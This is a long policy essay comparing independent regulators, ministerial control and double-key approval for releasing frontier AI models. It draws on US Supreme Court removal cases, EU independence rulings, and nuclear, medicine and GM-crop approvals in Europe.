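By September 2025 the same senators had dropped the independent body. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would put testing in the Department of Energy, under its secretary. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and hand over code, data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model whatever the tests found, and a minister would have no refusal to reverse. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly with licences and a new agency.

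ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has proposed a regulator with stronger powers. The British version of its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the AI Security Institute into a regulator that licenses large training runs, big data centres and new applications of licensed models. An AI Security Board could order a model shut down. Yet the regulator would sit under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the proposal does not bar the department's ministers from instructing it.

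The American version goes further towards formal independence. ControlAI would move the institute out of the Commerce Department and put it under a bipartisan commission, whose members would be nominated by the president, confirmed by the Senate and serve staggered terms. Staggered terms stop a new president from replacing all the commissioners at once only if the president cannot dismiss them, and the text includes no protection against dismissal. In a footnote, ControlAI also accepts that Congress might leave the institute in Commerce or move it to another department. The version for other countries would let national regulators withdraw licences and delete AI systems, but again without any rule against political reversal.

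ControlAI has since drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. The bill would also restrict the technologies that could lead to it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page. With such a ban, parliament itself would refuse approval in advance, though somebody would still have to decide which systems the ban covered. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the proposal as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

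Other British proposals would create a legal basis for oversight without settling whether ministers could override the regulator. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) describes an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps and monitor systemic risks. Holmes cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that found 89 per cent public support for an independent regulator, but people can want one and still expect ministers to step in occasionally. In *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, Figueiredo (2026) reports that speakers at an event in parliament in September 2026 called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the AI Security Institute. A statute would make the institute harder to abolish, but it would need a separate clause to stop ministers from directing the institute.

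### Laws that keep ministers out of individual cases

Australia already has a clause of this kind for genetically modified organisms. Its Gene Technology Regulator decides who may work with these organisms or release them into the environment. Under the Gene Technology Act, in the version published by the Australian Government (2016), the Regulator is "not subject to direction from anyone" on whether to issue a particular licence or what conditions to attach. The clause covers both approvals and refusals, so it also meets the demand that the two be treated equally.

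Australian ministers still have some influence. The Regulator can decline to consider an application if a licence would conflict with a general policy principle issued under the act. Before licensing most releases into the environment, the Regulator must ask the environment minister for advice and take it into account. Regulations can also exempt particular activities from licensing, and a 2007 amendment (Australian Government, 2007) allows emergency determinations that permit work without a licence. A government determined to allow a refused activity might try either route, but it would have to use a formal legal instrument and could not simply tell the Regulator what to decide.

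Sweden applies a similar rule to its whole administration. *The Instrument of Government* (2024), part of the Swedish constitution, forbids any public authority, including parliament and ministers, to determine how an agency decides a particular case that involves applying the law or exercising public power over an individual. Wenander explains in *Administrative Constitutional Review in Sweden* that Swedish agencies are separate from the ministries, unlike those in most of Europe. The government still has authority over them in other respects, and it appoints their leaders or decides who does. The central bank has wider protection and may not even ask for instructions on monetary policy or its other core tasks.

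The Swedish ban protects only decisions that the law gives to an agency. Parliament can reserve a decision for the government, as it did with the country's nuclear waste repository. Copying the Swedish rule for AI would therefore achieve little unless a statute also gave the regulator the power to approve models.

The EU's rule for data protection authorities was stricter about informal pressure. A 1995 directive required these authorities to act "with complete independence". In Germany, state governments could scrutinise the authorities that supervised private companies, and in principle could cancel and replace their decisions. Germany argued that the directive required independence only from the companies and other outside interests. In 2010 the court held that independence excluded any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the state's own. It also held that the risk of political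 influence was enough to break the rule, so the European Commission did not have to prove that any government had interfered.

Later rulings dealt with less direct control. Austria lost because its authority was formally part of the civil service, which could create an appearance of partiality, as Peers (2014) summarises. Hungary lost *Commission v Hungary* (2014) after it replaced its data protection supervisor with a new authority and ended the supervisor's term early. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2014) explained in its press release that the threat of early removal could itself lead a supervisor to comply in advance. A rule like this would have given Collin Burns a strong basis for challenging the removal from CAISI. But the judges were interpreting one directive, written to protect a fundamental right, and their rulings do not give safety regulators the same status.

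For nuclear power, the main international rule is weaker. Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention also requires each country to give its regulator adequate authority, money and staff. It had 95 parties in April 2024, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2024). Countries report on their compliance and review one another's reports at least every three years.

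The convention's separation requirement mainly addresses conflicts of interest. The convention does not forbid a minister to reverse a safety decision. It defines the regulator as whichever body has the legal authority to grant licences, so a country could arguably give that role to a minister who had no part in promoting nuclear power. A similar rule for AI would make the Commerce Department an awkward home for CAISI, because the department also promotes American industry. That rule would not stop a president or a security minister from overruling the centre.

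### The objection that nobody elected the regulator

Germany made the democratic objection in its data protection case, arguing that officials who can interfere with people's rights should take instructions from a government that answers to parliament. Majone quotes an American critic who warned in 1955 that independent commissions would replace the people's voice with that of experts. For AI, the worry is that a few unelected specialists could keep a valuable technology from a whole country, and that voters could not remove them.

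Supporters reply that elected politicians would still control the regulator, through general rules that apply to every company. Parliament would write the mandate and the safety standard, and could amend either. Ministers would still decide general policy, such as how much to spend on AI research or which risks deserve more attention. The EU court gave Germany much the same answer, saying that parliament or the government may appoint an independent authority's leaders, that parliament may define its powers and require regular reports, and that courts can check whether it has obeyed the law.

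Majone accepts that this kind of accountability has to be created. Politicians can delegate their powers but not their legitimacy, and this loss of legitimacy may be the greatest drawback of setting up an independent body. American agencies had to publish reasons, hear the public and face detailed review by judges. British utility regulators in the 1990s did much less. Under English law, they even had an incentive to keep their criteria vague, because courts found it harder to review a decision when the regulator gave no reasons.

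How far courts should go in reviewing an AI regulator's decisions is a difficult choice. Wenander writes in *Full Judicial Review or Administrative Discretion?* that Swedish administrative courts can conduct a full review and change an agency's decision. Such review would be a strong check on a mistaken AI regulator, but judges would have to assess contested evidence about what a model can do. If courts check only whether the regulator followed the law, much depends on how precisely parliament has written the standard. A statute that only required the regulator to refuse "unsafe" models would leave unelected specialists to decide how much risk the public should bear.

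## The view that elected leaders should decide

Supporters of political control would have a technical regulator test each model and advise a minister, who would decide whether to approve it. They argue that how much risk a country should accept is a political question, so someone voters can remove should answer it, even if testers understand the models better.

### What a minister can weigh

Suppose a regulator finds that a new model would help criminals break into poorly defended computer networks, but also help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own software. Specialists can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority to decide how many extra break-ins are acceptable in exchange for the repairs, or whether small firms that can't afford fast repairs should bear most of the harm.

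A safety regulator may give more weight to the harm a model could do than to the benefits lost by refusing it. If it approves a model that does serious harm, it can expect a public inquiry, but the people who would have benefited from a model it refused may never find out. A minister who refuses a model will hear complaints about the lost benefits from colleagues responsible for defence, health and the economy.

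Ministers also see secret intelligence. Tests can show what a model can do, but not whether a foreign service is trying to steal it or how close a rival state is to building its own. The letter that led to the Fable 5 suspension rested on a fear of foreign military use, which no test of the model alone could have confirmed. But a government can give regulators security clearances, and the June 2026 order put model testing partly in the hands of an intelligence agency. The need for secret information is therefore a better reason to share it with the regulator than to let a minister decide. Secrecy also weakens the voters' check on the minister, because voters cannot judge a decision whose reasons are classified.

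Elections are a weak check on decisions about AI models. Voters choose a government on taxes, health care and many other issues, and few would change their vote over one model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the Fable 5 letter, holds an appointed office. Defenders of political control can answer that a weak check is better than none. Ministers in a parliamentary system also face questions from legislators every week and can lose their jobs between elections.

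### Which tasks suit officials and which suit politicians

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, a 2007 article by Alesina and Tabellini, examines which tasks a society should give to elected politicians and which to independent officials. In their model, neither group is especially public-spirited. Politicians want to be re-elected, while officials want to look able because a good reputation brings better jobs or professional pride.

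The result of a policy, y, is the sum of the policymaker's ability (θ), effort (a) and luck (ε):

y = θ + a + ε

Voters and employers see only y. The policymakers choose how hard to work before they know how able they are at the task. V, the variance of ability, is large when policymakers differ widely, and N, the variance of luck, is large when results depend heavily on chance.

People who judge the official try to infer ability from the result, after discounting for luck, so an extra unit of effort raises the official's perceived ability by V/(V + N). The politician needs only to do better than voters expect from an average rival. An extra unit of effort raises the chance of doing so by 1/√(2π(V + N)), the height of a bell curve at its centre. Both work until the burden of a little more effort would outweigh the benefit. For simplicity, Alesina and Tabellini treat holding office and having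 a reputation for talent as equally valuable.

If N is 1 and the disutility of effort is a²/2, each policymaker's effort equals the gain just described. As ability becomes more varied, with V rising from 0.25 to 4, the official's effort rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the politician's falls from 0.36 to 0.18. The official has more reason to produce a good result when ability varies widely, because the result is then strong evidence of talent. The politician works less because re-election depends more on chance and less on effort.

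In this model, officials should handle tasks for which ability is uncertain or matters more than effort, and politicians should handle the rest. Difficult technical work usually goes to officials, whose professional peers can also judge it better than voters can.

AI approval involves an unusual amount of luck, because a regulator could approve several dangerous models before one caused a disaster. Alesina and Tabellini find that noisy results make both policymakers work less and don't settle which is better, but their formulas imply that the official's effort falls faster than the politician's. With V still at 4 and N raised to 96, both put in about 0.04, and the official no longer has an advantage. An AI regulator could recover some of that advantage by publishing its tests, so that other specialists could judge its work without waiting for a catastrophe.

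Alesina and Tabellini also consider how policymakers divide benefits. With three voters, a politician can win by giving half the benefits to each of two and nothing to the third. An official with clear instructions to divide them equally would treat voters better. Politicians will still want to keep such tasks, since handing out benefits helps them stay in office. They cite a study by Stuti Khemani of two Indian commissions that distributed money to the states. The independent commission's payments matched the official goals of fairness more closely than those of the commission that included politicians.

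A second article, Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (2008), covers policymakers with several tasks and adds most of the conditions in this table. The right-hand column applies them to AI.

| Feature of the task | Who is better placed | AI approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ability is uncertain and specialised | Officials | Few people can test a frontier model well |
| Politicians are tempted to think short-term | Officials | Release brings quick gains, while some harms come years later |
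| Vested interests have large stakes | Officials | A handful of rich developers want approval |
| Public preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable | Politicians | Societies have not settled how much AI risk to accept |
| The policy depends on other policies | Politicians | Release affects defence, trade and jobs |
| Losers need compensation | Politicians | An agency that only licenses models cannot pay displaced workers or victims of cyberattacks |

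The need for ability is mainly a reason for officials to make the finding, while the factors in the last three rows favor having politicians make the approval decision. But short-term thinking and pressure from developers affect the approval decision too. The model therefore supports giving ministers a say in release, but doesn't show that they should always make the final decision.

The model may also overstate how well officials' incentives serve the public. In it, officials work hard to impress future employers, who for an AI specialist are often the developers. This ambition improves regulation if developers hire the most competent testers, but leads to regulatory capture if they prefer lenient ones.

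### Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, the Constitution now limits how far Congress can protect a regulator from the president. The case that led to this limit began at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. They were told that their continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

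Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*. In that 1935 decision, the Supreme Court ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the president did not need to control it. On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

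Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. Officials use that power on the president's behalf, and the president can be responsible for them only if free to dismiss them. Roberts relied on James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the president and from the president to the public. Voters should know whom to blame when an agency misuses its power, but if several people share the power, each can blame the others.

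The majority also doubted that independent agencies escape politics. An agency freed from presidential oversight may become more responsive to Congress, which controls its budget and legal powers. An AI regulator would then face pressure from several committee chairs instead of one minister, and any of those chairs might have a developer or data centre in their state.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, accepted that accountability matters but said the Constitution also values stability and impartiality. Senator Daniel Webster had warned in 1835 that officials who feared dismissal would become servile. Presidents could already influence the FTC by choosing its chair, shaping its budget and dismissing commissioners who did their jobs badly. Sotomayor also argued that elected politicians, rather than judges, should decide how much independence a regulator needs. The Constitution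 does not mention a power of dismissal, and elected Congresses and more than a dozen presidents had agreed to create agencies whose leaders were protected from dismissal at will.

Supporters of political control have to answer Sotomayor's argument in other countries too. Members of a parliament that makes a regulator's findings binding are also elected leaders, and they may have good reasons to distrust what ministers will do in a particular case. The claim that voters' representatives should decide therefore doesn't by itself favour the minister over the parliament.

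Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given independent agencies wide powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought presidents would not control them. Presidents now control those agencies, and Gorsuch described a company out of favour with the White House that escapes one agency's investigation, then faces a new rule from a second and charges from a third. An AI developer in a dispute with the government could face the same treatment.

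### What Congress can still protect

The ruling struck down the FTC commissioners' removal protection, but the majority said it was not ruling on other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission that uses executive power. The dissenters listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the affected agencies. An AI commission that licensed models would almost certainly be in the same position, because the majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a legal mandate against private parties.

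The majority gave Congress more latitude over offices that use no executive power. Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, and an earlier case suggested that gathering information could count as such help. This is close to the distinction between a finding and an approval decision. Congress might be able to protect the head of an office that tests models with developers' consent and reports the results to legislators. The protection would probably fail if the office could compel a test or refuse a release, because it would then be acting against private parties. The justices have not ruled on such an office. Other proposals would avoid the problem by having private verifiers do the testing.

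Most of an AI agency's specialists would rank below its leaders, and the Supreme Court majority did not say whether Congress may protect these officers and civil servants from dismissal. Earlier decisions allow such protection for some of them. But Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the ruling invites arguments that the president may dismiss them as well.

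The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can also still set voting rules. Suppose a five-member AI commission needed four votes to approve a model. If the president dismissed two members for opposing a release, the remaining three could not approve it until the Senate confirmed replacements. The rule would not help a developer whose model the president wanted to block, because dismissing two members would also prevent approval.

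The White House can also control agencies by reviewing their rules, a practice that predates the ruling. For decades, its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has reviewed costly new rules from ordinary executive agencies. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, extended this review to many independent agencies. It also forbids officials from adopting a legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. An approval decision on one model is not a rule, so it would not normally need White House review. The general standard for approving models probably would need review, and a president could change the outcome of many later cases by weakening it.

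### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the day of the Slaughter ruling, the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that Trump could not yet dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. The allegations were unproven, and Cook could stay in office while contesting them (Mueller, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*, 2026). The majority also upheld the law that lets a president dismiss governors only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

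The justices treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. Both influenced the money supply, and no president fully controlled either. The majority in Cook's case wrote that the founders knew how much damage even a suspicion of political interference with money could do, and found that the Federal Reserve belonged to the same tradition as those two banks.

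An AI regulator could make a similar practical argument. If the public suspected that a president had cleared a model to help a friendly company, it might stop trusting any approval. Sotomayor asked why this reasoning should apply only to agencies that influence monetary policy. But an AI commission would be unlikely to qualify for the exception, because the majority based it on history, and no institution from the founding period resembles a regulator that licenses a commercial technology.

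Even the central bank's protection has unclear limits. The bank supervises and fines other banks, which looks much like executive power, and Jones Day notes that justices on both sides raised this problem. The 2025 order on White House review exempts the bank's monetary policy but not its supervision of other banks. The majority also did not define what counts as a good reason for dismissal, writing that it "need not fully demarcate the contours" of cause (quoted in Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*).

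### Whether the ruling changes much

In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the ruling will have modest effects. The heads of the FDA and of the agencies responsible for pollution and workplace safety have no legal protection against dismissal. Presidents have mostly left decisions on individual drugs to the FDA's scientists out of custom rather than legal obligation.

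Independent commissions were never very independent on general policy, because a president could choose the chair, who sets an agency's priorities. The Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally, under a chair who shared President Obama's approach. It repealed them under Trump's first chair. MacCarthy sees such swings as a normal part of democracy, since voters expect a new president to be able to change policy.

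This argument works well for general policy but less well for AI approvals, which are decisions about individual products. Before the ruling, a commissioner could vote against the president's wishes in a particular case and stay in office. MacCarthy accepts that a president can now dismiss anyone inclined to vote the "wrong" way, and that the main limit is the need to keep a quorum. He would still give a new digital regulator several members from both parties, because that offers some protection even without job security.

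The comparison with the FDA also depends on a custom of political restraint that took decades to form. An AI agency would start without one, and CAISI's director was forced out after four days, which suggests that the White House does not yet feel bound by such a custom there. MacCarthy himself acknowledges that the current administration may abandon this restraint at the FDA.

### Where politicians formally decide on expert advice

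In Britain and the European Union, political authorities have long formally approved products after specialists assess them. In the UK, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 make health ministers the licensing authority for medicines. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, part of the health department, assesses each application and grants or refuses the licence on their behalf. Ministers don't usually decide themselves, so it isn't meaningful to measure how often they follow the agency's advice. The arrangement became visible in December 2020, when the government announced that it had accepted the agency's recommendation to authorise the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine.

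A British AI law could easily copy this arrangement. Ministers would answer to parliament for the system, and specialists would decide nearly every case. It would have the same weakness that MacCarthy's account of the FDA shows. Ministers' restraint would depend on habit, and a minister determined to release a model would already have the formal power to do so.

The EU separates the adviser from the decision-maker more clearly. For medicines sold throughout the EU, a committee of experts at the European Medicines Agency gives an opinion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, consults the member states and then makes the legally binding decision. If it plans to depart from the opinion, it must explain its reasons in detail.

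The Commission almost always follows the agency's opinions on medicines. One exception was Orphacol, a treatment for rare liver disorders, which it refused to authorise in 2012 although the agency's experts had recommended approval. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal in 2013, and the medicine was authorised soon afterwards. A milder case was lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that the experts recommended for some patients in November 2024. The Commission exercised political control by asking them to reconsider in light of new safety information, which delayed the decision by a few months. The experts kept their opinion, and the Commission approved the drug in April 2025.

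Genetically modified crops formally go through a similar process. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and the Commission proposes a decision to the member states. The law lets the Commission consider "other legitimate factors" besides the scientific opinion. Member states have routinely failed to reach the large majority needed to accept or reject a proposal, which leaves the decision to the Commission. It has generally followed the authority's opinion and approved imports for food and animal feed.

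In 2005 the European Food Safety Authority gave a favourable opinion on growing a genetically modified maize called 1507. The European Commission had still not put the application to a final decision in 2013, when the EU's General Court ruled that it had unlawfully failed to act. The next year, 19 of the 28 member states opposed the maize. That was too few to reject it under the voting rules, but the Commission still did not approve it for cultivation. In 2015 the EU let countries ban the growing of authorised genetically modified crops on grounds such as land use or public policy, and 17 chose to exclude them from their entire territory.

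The difference between medicines and crops suggests that political authorities follow advice when the public broadly agrees about the product and when delay harms identifiable people. Patients waiting for a drug are easy to identify, whereas few European voters felt harmed by the wait for a new kind of maize. AI models could resemble either case. Customers and investors would object loudly to a delay, but a frightened public might welcome one. If it did, a favourable finding might have little influence on the decision, as happened with maize.

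The 2015 law also has an advantage over a binding scientific decision, because it let countries refuse a crop they did not want without having to pretend it was unsafe. A minister who could openly block an AI model to protect jobs would have less reason to press specialists to find it dangerous.

### Who takes the blame

The case for political control depends on voters knowing who made a decision, but ministers can avoid responsibility by attributing their decisions to expert advisers. Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the US constitutional convention of 1787, warned that a president given a weak council "will shelter himself under their sanction". During the Covid pandemic, British ministers often said that they were following the science. Scientists could estimate how far closing schools would slow infections, but their expertise could not determine how much lost education was worth accepting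 in return.

In European approvals, national governments and the European Commission can each shift the blame for a decision. When member states cannot agree on whether to approve a crop, each government can tell its voters that Brussels decided, and the Commission can reply that it followed its scientists and the law. Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, complained in 2016 that countries' failure to agree on the weedkiller glyphosate had forced the Commission to decide for them.

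Defenders of political control can answer that responsibility becomes unclear when one document contains both the finding and the decision. An AI regulator could publish its finding alone, without recommending release or refusal. The minister would then have to sign a separate decision stating which risks were acceptable and why. Saying "We followed the science" would not be an adequate reason, because the finding would not recommend a decision. Binding findings also make responsibility unclear, since a minister can blame the regulator for a bad approval and the regulator can blame a vague law.

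This answer works only if the regulator is free to publish its findings. While CAISI's recent findings on American models stay unpublished, voters cannot compare them with officials' decisions.

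## The view that technical and political bodies should each hold part of the decision

Under double-key approval, a product needs consent from two bodies. A technical regulator decides whether the product is safe enough, and a minister or planning body decides whether people want it. A minister could block an AI model that the regulator had cleared, but could not release one that the regulator had refused.

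People who favour this arrangement accept part of each of the previous two views. They agree that a minister's support cannot make up for a failed safety test, and that passing the test does not settle whether a country should accept the effects on jobs or defence. Some add that two checks will catch more mistakes than one, which is true only under certain conditions.

### What a second check does to errors

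Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Double-key approval, which requires both the technical and the political body to agree, works like their hierarchy, although neither body has to be the other's superior.

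Suppose the regulator would clear 10 per cent of unsafe models and refuse 10 per cent of safe ones. The minister, a worse judge of safety, would clear 30 per cent of unsafe models and refuse 20 per cent of safe ones. If both must consent and their mistakes are independent, they would approve 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent of unsafe models. They would also approve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of safe models and refuse the other 28 per cent.

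| Whose consent is needed | Unsafe models released | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's | 10% | 10% |
| The minister's | 30% | 20% |
| Both | 3% | 28% |
| Either | 37% | 2% |

Whether to require the minister's approval as well as the regulator's depends on how common unsafe models are and how much damage they do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe. The regulator alone would release 10 unsafe models and refuse 90 safe ones. If both had to approve, they would release 3 unsafe models and refuse 252 safe ones. Adding the minister would therefore stop seven more unsafe models but block 162 more safe ones, or about 23 for each unsafe model stopped. That would be worthwhile if the unsafe models could help somebody start a pandemic, but not if the worst they could do was write convincing spam.

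A committee of specialists might do better than the regulator and minister together. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the comparison to committees. If three independent teams, each as accurate as the regulator, decided by majority vote, they would release 2.8 per cent of unsafe models and refuse 2.8 per cent of safe ones. They would be about as safe as the regulator and minister together, with a tenth of the needless refusals. Three such teams would be difficult to find because few people can test a frontier model well. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, mentions an engineering theorem that unreliable components can make a completely reliable system, but only if there are infinitely many of them.

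### When the second check adds little

The 3 per cent figure depends on the two bodies making their mistakes independently. If the minister approves whatever the regulator approves, the error rates return to the regulator's own, with 10 per cent of unsafe models approved and 10 per cent of safe ones rejected. If the minister follows the regulator half the time and judges independently otherwise, 6.5 per cent of unsafe models are approved and 19 per cent of safe ones are rejected.

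Double-key approval works less well if the regulator shapes its findings to suit the minister. Such a regulator will release 30 per cent of unsafe models and refuse 20 per cent of safe ones, so the public would be better off with an honest regulator deciding alone. The regulator's staff therefore still need protection under double-key approval.

The two bodies may also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of unsafe models behave well in any test, so both bodies always clear them, and each body's overall error rate is unchanged. The share of unsafe models that get past both then rises from 3 per cent to about 6.3 per cent. A security agency with its own intelligence might catch a danger that the tests missed, but a minister who reads only the regulator's report cannot.

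The calculation also assumes that both bodies are judging safety, but under double-key approval the minister is supposed to judge something else. If the minister never considered safety and refused 20 per cent of models for other reasons, such as their effect on jobs, the two bodies together would approve 8 per cent of unsafe models, barely fewer than the regulator alone, and refuse 28 per cent of safe ones. Some of those extra refusals would not be mistakes, because a safe model can be unwanted. A government that wants only democratic consent from the minister should therefore expect little extra safety. If it wants the minister to be a second safety check, it has to give the minister separate advisers and let them repeat some of the regulator's work.

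### Finland's separate tests

Finland's *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987) requires, in consecutive sections, that the use of nuclear energy be in line with "the overall good of society" and that it be safe. A company that wants to build a nuclear plant first asks the government for a decision-in-principle. The proposed host municipality must support the project, and the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) gives a preliminary safety assessment. STUK's guide, *Before construction of nuclear facility*, calls the decision partly political because nobody has yet examined the technology in detail. Parliament then keeps or cancels the government's approval. In 1993 it cancelled the approval for a fifth reactor by 107 votes to 90.

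The detailed safety review comes with the later licences to build and operate. In December 2021 the waste company Posiva applied to operate a permanent underground repository for spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto. STUK backed the application in August 2026. By then its staff and outside experts had put more than 250 person-years of work into the project, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The government granted the licence, the first for any such repository, in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

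Finland's government could not have granted an operating licence for Posiva's spent nuclear fuel disposal facility without a favourable statement from STUK, the nuclear safety regulator, as the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment explained in *TEM valmistelee Posivan käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitoksen käyttöluvan* (2026). Even with the licence, Posiva may not start operating the facility until STUK has carried out a further inspection. STUK can therefore stop the project both before and after the government's decision.

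On the day STUK published its opinion, environment minister Sari Multala predicted that the government would grant the licence unanimously. She told the news agency STT that all the governing parties strongly supported nuclear energy and that there should be no problem now that STUK was in favour, according to Demokraatti's *Ympäristöministeri* (2026). She relied on STUK for safety and answered a political question that Finland had largely settled years earlier. A division by subject should work this way, but it also means that Finland has only one real check on the repository's safety.

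Finland may soon remove one of the political checks. Under a government bill of March 2026, parliament would receive a report on each decision-in-principle instead of voting on it (Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law*). The government wants faster projects and more investment, and plans for the law to take effect in January 2027 (World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*). By contrast, when Estonia's parliament passed the country's first nuclear energy law in 2026, it added a requirement that any plant have its consent as well as the regulator's and the government's (BalticWind.EU's *Estonia's parliament passes Nuclear Energy and Safety Act*). Estonia has no nuclear plants yet, so its politicians still have to decide whether to have one.

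### Forsmark, where two advisers disagreed

Sweden plans to bury its spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark in 6,000 copper canisters surrounded by clay, about 500 metres down in the bedrock. The nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, applied for permission in 2011 under two laws. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority reviewed the project under the Nuclear Activities Act, and the Land and Environment Court reviewed it under the Environmental Code. Both laws leave the decision to the government.

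The Supreme Administrative Court of Sweden (2023) later explained why the Environmental Code gives ministers this role. Lawmakers wanted a body that would weigh environmental protection against employment and regional policy and, above all, could be held politically accountable.

The two advisers reported on the same day in January 2018. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommended approval and would settle the remaining details in later reviews (*Pronouncement on repository applications made to the Swedish Government*, 2018). The Land and Environment Court, Nacka District Court (2018), considered the site suitable but had doubts about the canisters. It listed five processes, including several kinds of corrosion, that might weaken the copper more than SKB had allowed for, so it could not conclude that the repository met the safety authority's limit on risk. It considered the project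 permissible only if SKB produced evidence that the canisters would last.

The court and the authority disagreed about both chemistry and timing. The authority was willing to wait until later stages of the project, which will take about 70 years, to settle open questions. The court held that SKB had to meet the burden of proof before approval and that research planned for afterwards could not count. AI regulators will face the same choice when a developer promises to fix a weak safeguard after release.

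Accounts of the court's advice differed. World Nuclear News' *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository* described both the authority's and the court's opinions as positive. SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* contrasted the authority's "clear yes" with the court's opinion, which was positive in several respects but asked for more documentation. MKG, an environmental group that monitors the project, wrote that the court had said no.

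SKB sent the government more evidence on the canisters in 2019. The two host municipalities also had a veto under the Environmental Code, and both voted in favour, Oskarshamn in 2018 and Östhammar in 2020. The government approved the project on 27 January 2022. In *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022), the Government of Sweden sided with the safety authority and called the method safe over a very long period. MKG's *The Swedish government disregards the opinion of the environmental court* (2022) objected that nobody had taken the doubts about the copper seriously.

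Environmental groups asked the Supreme Administrative Court to overturn the approval, but it refused in 2023. The judges noted that scientific objections to the canisters had led to new analyses, which had not changed the conclusions about safety. They also found that the law's general rules left the government considerable room for judgement. The Land and Environment Court later granted the environmental permit and set conditions, according to World Nuclear News' *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository*.

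The government responded to the Land and Environment Court by asking for the missing evidence and waiting for it, but ministers, rather than the court, judged whether that evidence was good enough. Sweden had given the political decision to politicians so that they could weigh jobs and regional policy, but they also ended up judging a technical question about the corrosion of copper. The same could happen with AI if a civilian testing centre and an intelligence agency reached different conclusions about a model. Giving each body a veto would avoid this, but the more cautious one would then always win.

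### Nuclear power stations in Britain

A new nuclear power station in England needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, planning consent from a minister, and permits from the Environment Agency. The agency also advises on the planning application, and the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice Note Eleven, Annex D* treats advising and permitting as separate roles.

At Sizewell C, in Suffolk, the energy secretary overrode planning advice but could not bypass the safety regulator. Planning inspectors recommended refusing consent, mainly because the developer had not secured a permanent water supply. The energy secretary granted it anyway in July 2022. At that point the Office for Nuclear Regulation was satisfied with nearly everything in the site licence application, but it was still withholding the licence because it wanted the company to settle its shareholders' agreement and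 the ownership of the land. It issued the licence in May 2024.

The developer could carry on with other preparations during those two years, so the second approval delayed the project by less than that. The minister also had to sign and publish the reasons for disagreeing with the inspectors. Opponents therefore knew who had made the decision and could challenge the reasons in court, though they lost.

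### Planners who can depart from safety advice

Elsewhere in the British planning system, safety specialists give advice but have no part in the decision. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises councils on building near sites that store dangerous substances, such as chemical works and gas depots. It draws three zones around each site according to the estimated risk, then considers how many people would use the new building and how easily they could escape. It either advises against permission or does not. For example, it would advise against a school in the middle zone, but not against a few houses.

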